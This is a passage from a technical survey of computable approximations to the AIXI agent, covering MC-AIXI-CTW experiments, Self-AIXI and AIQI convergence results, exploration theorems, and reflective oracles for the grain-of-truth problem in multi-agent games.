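V̂(ha) is the average reward after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. T(h) is the number of visits to history h, and T(ha) is the number of times the planner chose a there. The planner first tries any actions it has not yet tried. Suppose that, in 100 visits, left averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and right averaged 0.5 over 10. With C = 0.5, left scores 0.71 and right scores 0.84, so the planner tries right again. With C = 0.1, left scores 0.62 and right scores 0.57, so it continues with left. A lower C therefore produces a deeper and narrower search.

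During a simulation, the planner updates the context trees with each imagined percept as if the agent had received it. This lets a plan account for what the agent would learn along the way. Afterwards the planner reverses the updates one by one, which is much faster than rebuilding the trees.

### How accurate the estimates are

For a fixed policy, this kind of sampling gives an error bound, which policy evaluation under ξ lacks. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 independent simulations has less than a 0.1% chance of differing from the policy's value under the mixture by more than 0.02. Four times as many simulations would halve this margin at the same probability.

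The planner's own averages are less reliable because they include random rollouts and exploratory choices, so early estimates of a good plan's value may be too low. But as the number of simulations grows, the search tree fills in and the estimates converge to the exact m-step expectimax values. Veness and colleagues derive this convergence from Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof for simpler environments.

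The value under the mixture can still differ from the value in the real environment. Veness and colleagues bound this difference for environments that a set of suffix trees with fixed probabilities describes exactly. If the j-th tree has Lⱼ leaves and a code of ℓⱼ bits, and rewards are at most r, then over a life of b cycles the expected squared difference averages at most

(2m³r²/b) · Σ [ℓⱼ + Lⱼ · (½ log₂(b/Lⱼ) + 1)]

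As an example, consider the case of two trees with eight leaves and 15-bit codes, a horizon of four steps and rewards of at most 1, so values lie between 0 and 4. For a life of 10,000 cycles, the bound is 1.6, which is of little use. For a million cycles it is 0.023, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.15.

This guarantee does not hold when the environment is outside the class. For example, suppose a light shows which of two doors hides a reward, and the agent must then walk through a corridor for 30 cycles to reach them. An agent that remembers only 24 cycles no longer remembers the light when it reaches the doors, so it values each door at about half the reward. More simulations would reduce the random variation in this estimate but would not correct it.

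The bound also assumes that the policy whose value the agent estimates is the one that produced the history. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses what happens when one policy collects the data and the agent then evaluates another. As in Li and Teng's bound, η is the model's extra expected loss compared with the ideal mixture, here in bits per episode. Choose a number c of at least 1, and call a situation poorly covered if the new policy reaches it more than c times as often as the old one did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's value for the new policy differs from the ideal mixture's value by at most

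δ + √(½ · ln 2 · c · η)

where δ is the probability that the new policy enters a poorly covered situation. With η = 0.01, c = 4 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.14.

In one of Suwandi's examples, the data come from a policy that always takes a safe action, which pays off half the time. The model predicts this probability exactly, so η is 0. But it predicts that a second action pays off 10% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The agent keeps choosing the safe action, so it never gets the data that would correct this error.

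The planner in MC-AIXI-CTW selects exploratory actions only if the information gained would increase reward within its horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent also take random actions, at a rate that fell over time. In Pac-Man the rate was almost 100% at first and about 37% after 100,000 cycles.

### The experiments of 2010

The agent learned eight small tasks without being told their rules. After each training period, Veness and colleagues measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that evaluates each possible next action by random rollouts alone. The table gives the training and computation the agent needed to come close to the best possible score.

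| Task | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward with tree search | Reward with rollouts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
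| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper for a certain win. With this strategy, a quarter of all rounds are certain wins and the others break even on average, so the average reward is 0.25. The planner without a search tree averaged only 0.20.

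Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards in which bluffing matters. The agent moved second against an opponent that played a game-theoretically optimal strategy, so it could win at most 1/18 (about 0.056) of a chip per round on average. It reached approximately this level.

The extended tiger task requires longer plans. Gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other, and the agent must listen for the tiger while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. Random actions after the first step usually end badly, so rollouts alone undervalue listening. In most of the other tasks, the two planners did about equally well. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the modest tasks they chose, where learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

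The researchers compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier agents that also learn from raw histories. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum introduced in 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ combines a predictor based on Lempel-Ziv data compression with dynamic programming. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where the researchers ran all three. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. Active-LZ learned slowly and could not handle noughts and crosses, because it must consider every possible percept in each cycle.

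The comparison with U-Tree is less certain than the one with Active-LZ. U-Tree had no public reference implementation, so the researchers wrote their own and chose many of its settings. They could check their Active-LZ program against published results. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent, Veness, Ng and colleagues also compared the agent directly with those results. In biased rock-paper-scissors, their agent played optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still short of optimal play after 100 million.

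Pac-Man was by far the largest test, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent observed only nearby walls, food and ghosts in direct line of sight, and whether it could smell food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with both more training and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors, probably in part because a memory of under four cycles and a horizon of four moves gave it little reason to prefer one direction there. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version of the game, so the result doesn't show how close the agent came to optimal play.

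Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because it would need far too much experience to predict them with suffix trees.

### Sampling from a universal class

*A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (Di Franco, 2010) tries to keep a much larger class of models, recurrent neural networks, which can simulate any Turing machine if their size and precision are unlimited. A network outputs a prediction at every step, so the agent never has to wait for a program that may run forever. The network's speed relative to the environment sets the time limit. Di Franco compares the result to AIXItl, with statistical estimates replacing proofs that a program never overestimates its own value.

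A network's prior weight depends on how many bits are needed to describe its connection strengths precisely enough. If small changes to a connection hardly affect the output, a few bits are enough to describe its strength. Complex networks have tiny weights, so simple random sampling would almost never draw them. Di Franco therefore uses a method for estimating the probabilities of rare events, which keeps the most extreme part of each sample and draws new networks near it.

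As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the sampled networks, and often only a few networks keep much weight. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each network. Four networks with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of only 1.9. When the effective sample size falls below half the number of networks, the algorithm replaces the low-weight networks with slightly altered copies of the high-weight ones.

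To plan, the agent uses the networks to generate continuations that contain both percepts and its own actions. It groups these by their first action and picks the action with the highest average reward. This average depends on the later actions the networks predict the agent will take, which may be far from the best plan.

The number of samples is a serious obstacle. Di Franco suggests 2^N samples for a network with N adjustable numbers, which is about 10^30 for a network with 100. He proposes building large networks from small modules to reduce the computation needed, and leaves experiments to a planned second part. The paper describes how to sample from a universal class, but does not show that a feasible sample would be good enough.

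### Asking better questions about the history

Later work kept context tree weighting but changed how the trees branch. An ordinary suffix tree branches on the last bit, then the one before it, and so on. The recursion works just as well if each node branches on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history. A single question, such as whether more than a tenth of recent medical tests were positive, can then summarise hundreds of bits.

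*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) presents an agent of this kind, Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its questions are statements in a formal logic, which makes it easy to add background knowledge. Since too many questions would slow learning, the agent first selects those that help predict rewards. It draws random groups of questions and builds a decision rule for each reward from each group. It then removes from each rule every question whose answer never changes the output, and keeps the questions that remain most often.

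The main test was an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. The agent saw incomplete and unreliable test results, and at each step it could vaccinate or quarantine part of the population or do nothing. The agent started with 1,489 possible questions. Two methods that build decision trees from the same questions did not improve with training, while Φ-AIXI-CTW learned sensible strategies. It relied almost entirely on quarantine when vaccination could reduce the risk of infection only to a quarter, but when vaccination could reduce the risk to a twentieth, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments.

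In the second case, the agent kept vaccinating people for whom further doses had no effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of the available questions recorded this, so the agent could not learn it from any amount of data. The method of selecting questions also mattered. With a standard method, the agent's rewards did not improve during training and even fell.

### Adding models during a run

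If the questions are inadequate, a human operator can supply better ones while the agent is running. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) presents DynamicHedgeAIXI, which accepts new models from the operator and drops old ones. Each model is a mixture of trees like those in Φ-AIXI-CTW. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the observed reward.

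A new model has no track record, so DynamicHedgeAIXI weights it as if it had predicted as well as the agent's whole mixture so far. Suppose two models started with weights of 1, which have since fallen to 0.08 and 0.02. A third model then enters with their average, 0.05, which gives it a third of the total weight. If the new model gives the next reward a probability of 0.8 and the other two each give it 0.2, the new model's share rises to two thirds.

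Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's value estimates stay close to those of the best sequence of available models. The expected cumulative squared difference is at most 4km³r² · ln N, where k is the number of switches between models in that sequence and N is the number of models the agent has ever had. This expectation assumes that the environment behaves as the sequence of models predicts, so the theorem does not bound the error in the real environment if every available model is badly wrong.

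In the experiments, a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight every 4,000 steps. A program stood in for the human operator and supplied models with a growing share of informative questions, starting at 5%. The agent learned more slowly when each new model inherited the weight of the model it replaced, especially in a task where a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. But giving new models a fresh weight made DynamicHedgeAIXI less stable than U-Tree in biased rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, because it kept shifting weight to new models.

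These tests show that the agent can use better models when they arrive, but in the tests better models were certain to arrive. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach places a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert and suggest generating some of the questions automatically.

The original agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, remains a standard of comparison. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) compare it with an agent that learns values without simulating the environment. They test both agents on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid.

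## Learning values from experience instead of planning

A planner such as MC-AIXI-CTW repeats much of its work at every step. An agent that learns can store the results and reuse them. Game programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, for example, train a network to predict the moves their search would choose, so later searches start from better guesses. Two universal agents rely on learning even more. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and maximises over only one step, while AIQI predicts its future reward directly and has no model of the environment.

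### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define Self-AIXI with two mixtures. The mixture ξ predicts percepts, as in AIXI. The mixture ζ predicts the agent's own actions and is a weighted sum over a class of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Bayes' rule updates the weights ω after each action the agent takes. Suppose the class contains two policies with equal weights, one that goes right 90% of the time and one that goes right 10% of the time. Self-AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to going right. If it goes right, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of going right on the next step rises to 0.82.

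Together, the two mixtures generate complete futures. Self-AIXI can therefore evaluate an action on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. With a constant discount factor γ, the action value is

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V_ξ^ζ(hae)]

where V_ξ^ζ is the value of the policy ζ under ξ. The same number is a weighted average over all pairs of a policy and an environment:

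Q(h, a) = Σ_π Σ_ν ω(π | h, a) · w(ν | h) · Q_ν^π(h, a)

Here Q_ν^π(h, a) is the value of taking action a in environment ν and then following π. The policy weights are updated on a, because taking an action is evidence for policies that take it. Catt and colleagues leave this update out of their formula, which can give a different value.

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value:

π_S(h) = argmaxₐ Q(h, a)

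AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, while this one has a maximum only at the present step.

Choosing this way is never worse than behaving as predicted. The value of the predicted behaviour, V_ξ^ζ(h), is the average of Q(h, a) over the predicted actions, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The same holds at every later step, so an agent that always takes the maximising action does at least as well under ξ as ζ would. The better actions then become part of the history, Bayes' rule shifts weight to policies that take them, and the next evaluation is based on better predicted behaviour. In conventional reinforcement learning, this cycle of evaluating and improving a policy is called policy iteration.

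### Convergence to AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI under ξ approaches the best possible value under ξ, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The true environment belongs to the class that ξ mixes.
- Self-AIXI itself belongs to the class of policies that ζ mixes.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly the predicted behaviour can do after actions the agent doesn't take.

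AIXI also needs the first assumption. The second assumption rules out the most obvious choice for ζ, a mixture of all computable policies, because Self-AIXI with a universal ξ is not computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* therefore restates the agent with reflective oracles, which provide a suitable class.

The third assumption is the most questionable. It concerns the shortfall, which is the difference between the best possible value and the value of the predicted behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the worst next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger, and with γ = 0.99, only about 1% larger. The proof needs this limit because otherwise the loss at each step could be small even when a much better plan starts with an action the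 agent never takes.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this with an environment that has two actions, up and down. Always going up gives a reward of 0.85 at every step. After a switch to down, the first reward is 0, but each further step down gives 1. Going back up costs another reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the values for an agent that has always gone up are:

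| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep going up | 0.85 |
| Go down and stay down | 0.90 |
| Go down once, then up | at most 0.81 |

AIXI goes down, but Self-AIXI goes up forever if ζ predicts that it would go back up after one step down. Given that prediction, Self-AIXI values going up at 0.85 and going down at no more than 0.81. Because it never goes down, it never gets evidence against the prediction. The shortfall is 0.05 after going up and at least 0.10 after going down, so it at least doubles, while the permitted increase is 11%.

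The mixture ξ predicts this environment almost perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from the agent's beliefs about itself. The proof uses a universal machine chosen to make these beliefs very likely from the start, so it doesn't show that Self-AIXI fails on ordinary machines. Wyeth (2025) had independently pointed out the problem in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* without a rigorous proof.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the theorem covers only values under ξ. To show that Self-AIXI also earns as much reward as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues assume that ξ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI were in control. This is another strong assumption, because the data come from Self-AIXI's actions, not AIXI's. AIXI itself can stop exploring too early, so Self-AIXI may do the same even if it matches AIXI.

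### AIQI

AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, estimates action values without predicting percepts. Kim and Lee introduced it in February 2026 as the first agent of this kind with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. At each step t, it tries to predict the return over the next H steps:

R = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁)

It rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M, so that only M values are possible. With M = 10, for example, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. Write z for the rounded return. A Bayesian mixture ψ of return predictors gives a probability to each value of z, given the history and a possible next action. AIQI then chooses an action as follows:

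1. For each action a, calculate the expected return Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h, a).
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest Q̂.
3. With probability τ, pick an action at random, with equal chances for all.

The mixture learns from examples of past returns. AIQI inserts each return into the history between the action and the percept of the step where the return begins, but it can't compute that return until H steps later. With H = 2, the return at step 6 includes the reward at step 7, which is still unknown when the agent chooses its action for step 7.

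AIQI therefore writes in a return only every N steps, where N is at least H. With H = N = 2, the record it uses at step 7 is

a₁ z₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ z₃ e₃ a₄ e₄ a₅ z₅ e₅ a₆ e₆ a₇

and the next symbol to predict is z₇. At step 8, it uses another record, with returns at steps 2, 4 and 6. In general it needs N such records, each with its own predictor. Bayes' rule updates these predictors only on the returns. The actions and percepts serve as context.

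The returns in the record depend on what AIQI did afterwards, so AIQI, like Self-AIXI, evaluates its own behaviour and then improves on it. But AIQI does not need an explicit model of its actions or simulated futures. The proof that it is near-optimal also requires the class of return predictors to include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy.

### One decision by three agents

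In this invented game, each round has at most two steps, and the agent goes left or right at each. Going left first gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the round. Going right first gives no reward and leads to a second step, where going right again gives 1 and going left gives 0. We ignore discounting and rounding, and count only rewards from the current round.

All three agents have played many rounds, choosing at random. They went right first in ten of these rounds, and right again in three of those ten. AIXI and Self-AIXI have learned the rules. Self-AIXI and AIQI predict using simple frequencies.

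| Agent | How it evaluates going right | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | the best second action gives 1 | 0.4 | 1 | right |
| Self-AIXI | it expects to go right again with probability 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | left |
| AIQI | three of ten returns were 1, the others 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | left |

Self-AIXI and AIQI get the same value in different ways. Self-AIXI multiplies a reward from its environment model by the probability of its own next action, while AIQI only averages past returns.

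Without exploration, both agents would now go left forever. But suppose each sometimes picks a random action and happens to go right first. At the second step, both prefer to go right again because it gives a reward of 1 immediately. After one such round, the frequency is 4/11, or 0.36. After two, it is 5/12, or 0.42, which is high enough that both agents prefer to go right first. With an exploration rate of 1%, an agent accidentally goes right first about once in 200 rounds, so the change takes about 400 rounds. AIXI doesn't need these rounds because it works out the second action in advance.

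### Why the agent has to explore

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This relaxes the strong standard defined earlier. With probability 1, the gap to the best possible value must eventually stay at or below ε, but it need not shrink to zero. The theorem gives conditions for AIQI's four settings, and the last column applies them to ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Setting | Condition | Example |
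|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 0.001 |
| Number of return values M | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 1,000 |
| Horizon H | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight lies beyond it | 66 steps |
| Period N | at least H + log_γ(ε/5) | 104 steps |

The conditions contain the factor 1 − γ because small losses at successive steps add up, as they do for the ε-optimal version of AIXI.

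A guarantee this strong requires random exploration. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard. Their proof uses two environments that give the policy the same observations and rewards. In the first, going up gives 1/2 and going down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, three consecutive steps down reduce the value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36. A policy whose gap from the optimal value shrinks to zero must therefore stop taking three steps down in a row after some step T.

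The second environment is identical up to step T. After that, the third consecutive step down and each one following it give a reward of 1. The policy never takes three consecutive steps down after step T, so its experience is the same in both environments and its value is at most 0.5. Always going down would have a value of 0.81. For any computable discount function, a similar construction gives a gap of at least 1/4 between the two policies' values.

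Kim and Lee cite this result as showing that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. The published proof works as written for ε below 1/8, but does not directly cover the rest of that range. For example, a run of three steps down lowers the value by about 0.14 in the first environment, so a policy with a tolerance of 0.2 could keep making such runs and discover the reward.

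An agent that explores at random can make these runs without planning them. With τ = 0.001 and two actions, AIQI has a probability of at least 0.0005³ of going down three times in a row from any step, so it will eventually do this, though it could take billions of steps. Before each random choice, the expected loss from exploring is small, so the agent's value stays close to the best possible. By contrast, a deterministic policy that is about to make the run is certain to incur the full loss.

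Kim and Lee also add random exploration to Self-AIXI and prove that it then becomes asymptotically ε-optimal without the sensible off-policy condition. The achievable ε depends on the exploration rate. The theorem still requires the true environment and the agent itself to belong to the classes of the two mixtures.

These guarantees don't include a time by which the gap becomes small. In Kim and Lee's proof, AIQI's predictions have to be accurate even for plans it rarely tries. Each action in such a plan may have a probability of only 0.0005, so the proof multiplies the possible prediction error by 2,000 for each further step. For the settings in the table, the error must fall to about 10^(−129) before the guarantee takes effect. AIQI may do well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't show this.

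Exploration at a constant rate is also dangerous. If one of two actions is fatal, AIQI with τ = 0.001 will take it at random about once in 2,000 steps, even after learning to avoid it. The guarantee allows this for the same reason it allows inescapable traps.

Exploration doesn't help AIQI if another policy generates the history. Kim and Lee prove this with a game much like the example above. If the other policy usually fails to complete a good plan, AIQI learns that starting the plan has a low value and chooses something else. AIXI can use the same data to learn the rules of the game and complete the plan itself.

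### Experiments with self-prediction and return prediction

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in MC-Self-AIXI, a modified version of MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the random actions in rollouts with actions drawn from a second context tree model, which predicts the agent's own actions. The agent still uses tree search, so the experiment tests whether self-prediction improves planning, not whether it can replace planning.

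Each agent ran once on each of five tasks for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per action. The table shows the average reward over the last 2,000 steps. Kuhn poker has a different reward scale here than in the results of Veness and colleagues.

| Task | Random rollouts | Self-predicted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
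| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the first three tasks as wins for self-prediction and the other two as draws. With one run per task, the small differences mean little. The large ones need caution too, because the original agent did surprisingly badly. In the cheese maze, Veness and colleagues' agent had reached 1.28 after only 2,500 training cycles with the same number of simulations. Exploration may explain part of the difference, since Catt and colleagues' agents took only about 200 random actions per run.

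Kim and Lee tested return prediction with AIQI-CTW, which uses one context tree model for each of the N records and needs no simulations. In biased rock-paper-scissors, it calculates the probabilities of nine possible returns for each of three actions, 27 probabilities in all. In the same game, MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations of up to four steps for each action.

Kim and Lee ran both agents eight times on each of three tasks and plotted their average rewards against computing time. AIQI-CTW did better on all three within the limited time. It also had ten times as much experience, taking 100,000 steps in each run while MC-AIXI-CTW took 10,000. MC-AIXI-CTW's search was also small, with 40 simulations per action on the 4 × 4 grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

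These tests used settings far from those in the theorem. The horizon was between 2 and 12 steps, there were 9 or 13 possible returns, and N was equal to H. The results therefore show that return prediction can save time on small tasks, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee.

### Where the incomputability has gone

Self-AIXI removes the maximisation over future actions, but it still has to evaluate a policy under ξ. As shown earlier, no program can estimate the value of even a simple computable policy under ξ to within 0.3 after every history. Self-prediction therefore makes each decision simpler without making the values computable. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that Self-AIXI is incomputable for universal classes of environments.

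AIQI doesn't use ξ, but its predictor ψ has the same difficulty. If ψ mixes all lower semicomputable return predictors, a computer can approximate ψ's predictions but can't bound the error, as with Solomonoff's prior.

A computable predictor such as context tree weighting avoids this, but then AIQI cannot be near-optimal in all computable environments. An environment can run the same predictor and reward only the action that AIQI does not prefer, as with other computable policies. With two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, AIQI earns at most 1/2 per step on average, even if its estimates are always tied, while another policy could earn 1. Kim and Lee's theorem does not cover this environment, because the true distribution of returns lies outside the predictor's class.

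The error in AIQI's estimates comes from rounding, the limited horizon, and the predictor. With the settings in the table, rounding and the limited horizon each contribute at most 0.001. The predictor's error has no such general limit, and more experience may not correct it if the return depends on something too far back for the context tree to cover, like the light in the earlier example with two doors.

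AIQI can check a prediction after H steps by comparing it with the actual return, but only for the action it took. With two actions and τ = 0.001, it tries the action with the lower estimated return only about once in 2,000 steps, so if that estimate is too low, it can go uncorrected for a long time.

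## Agents that must predict agents as powerful as themselves

The convergence results for AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all assume that the agent's hypotheses include what it faces. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this condition "a grain of truth" in a 1993 paper on repeated games. The condition often fails when the world contains other learning agents, because the best reply to a class of hypotheses is usually harder to compute than anything in the class. For example, environments that contain another AIXI agent are outside the class that ξ mixes, so AIXI may never learn even the value of its own policy there.

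### A class that one strategy breaks

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives invented payoffs for one player.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
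| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose each player considers only the policies π₀, π₁, π₂, … and π∞. Policy πₜ cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Policy π∞ defects only after the other player has.

This class contains its own best replies. After any defection, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the other player is likely enough to defect soon. Two Bayesian players therefore both have a grain of truth, and they eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

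Once tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, is added, the class no longer contains a best response to each of its policies. With a discount constant of 0.5, always cooperating and always defecting against tit for tat both have a value of 3. Alternating between defecting and cooperating has a value of 3.33, the highest possible. But no policy in the class alternates against tit for tat, since πₜ never cooperates again after a defection and two tit-for-tat players always cooperate. A player who is almost sure of facing tit for tat will therefore do something that the other player considers impossible.

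Adding the alternating policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that each addition changes the other player's beliefs, and therefore its best reply, which may again lie outside the class. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general not other programs with the same oracle. Predicting those would take a stronger oracle, and the same problem would arise between programs that had the stronger one.

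A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy. It answers questions about programs that may themselves query the same oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
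- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Let T be a program that queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, T would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule permits a random answer. No other probability is consistent. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that T output 1 with probability 0.3.

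A program may also run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can choose freely in between. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in some consistent way, and so turns every semimeasure into a full probability distribution.

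Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof, which uses a fixed-point theorem, doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a search that converges to one. It numbers all possible queries and proceeds in stages:

1. At stage k, it writes a table that gives each of the first k queries a probability of the answer 1, as a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. It runs the programs in these queries for k steps each, using the table as the oracle, and checks that no entry contradicts the results.
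3. If the table passes, the search extends it to the next query and refines the earlier entries slightly. If no extension passes, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice.

At every stage, some table passes, because the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle always pass. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often. The entries therefore converge, which makes the resulting oracle limit computable. The search is too slow to be practical, since stage 10 alone has about 10^30 possible tables.

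Such an oracle can't solve the halting problem. If a program could use it to do so, the program could work out the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself and do the opposite with certainty, so no answer would be consistent.

### A class that contains its own optimal agents

Leike and colleagues define a class of environments as all programs with access to one reflective oracle, which fills in any missing probabilities. The class contains a universal mixture over its environments and an optimal policy for each environment, including the mixture.

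With the oracle, an agent can again bound the error in its estimate of a policy's value. It can find the probability of a percept by repeated halving, using ten queries to get within 1/1,024, without running the environment program. It can then sum expected rewards up to the effective horizon to calculate the value to any chosen accuracy.

The oracle also settles ties between actions. To choose between left and right, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

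½ · (1 + V\*(left) − V\*(right))

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.65 and 0.60, the probability is 0.525, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent goes left. If both values are 0.65, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. With more actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

If the oracle is limit computable, so are these optimal policies. This is consistent with the earlier result that some environments have no limit computable optimal policy, because those environments sometimes stop producing percepts. In the new class, the oracle supplies a percept when a program would have produced none.

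*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts this as a conceptual drawback because programs that never halt add arbitrary probabilities to the mixture. The mixture still learns to predict every environment in the class, but an agent that uses it cannot represent the possibility that its percepts end, which AIXI's semimeasures can express.

### Known games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player would gain more than ε by doing so. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents which choose their actions with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium in any one-shot game. In matching pennies, for example, the first player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the second wins if the sides differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal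 probability. The agents get this randomness from the oracle's answers to tied comparisons.

Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If two drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. The agents therefore coordinate largely because they share an oracle.

In a repeated game, the players can instead learn each other's policies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with a grain of truth approach an ε-Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. In 2016, Leike and colleagues stated that their class meets these conditions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, points out that the 2016 paper did not prove this, and supplies the missing class of policies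 and the proof. It also corrects the claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

Several impossibility theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar's results from 1997 and 2005 require, roughly, that for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always chooses actions that the random one takes with reasonable probability. The reflective class violates this requirement because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program in a list and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere in that list, so each differs from this policy at some step.

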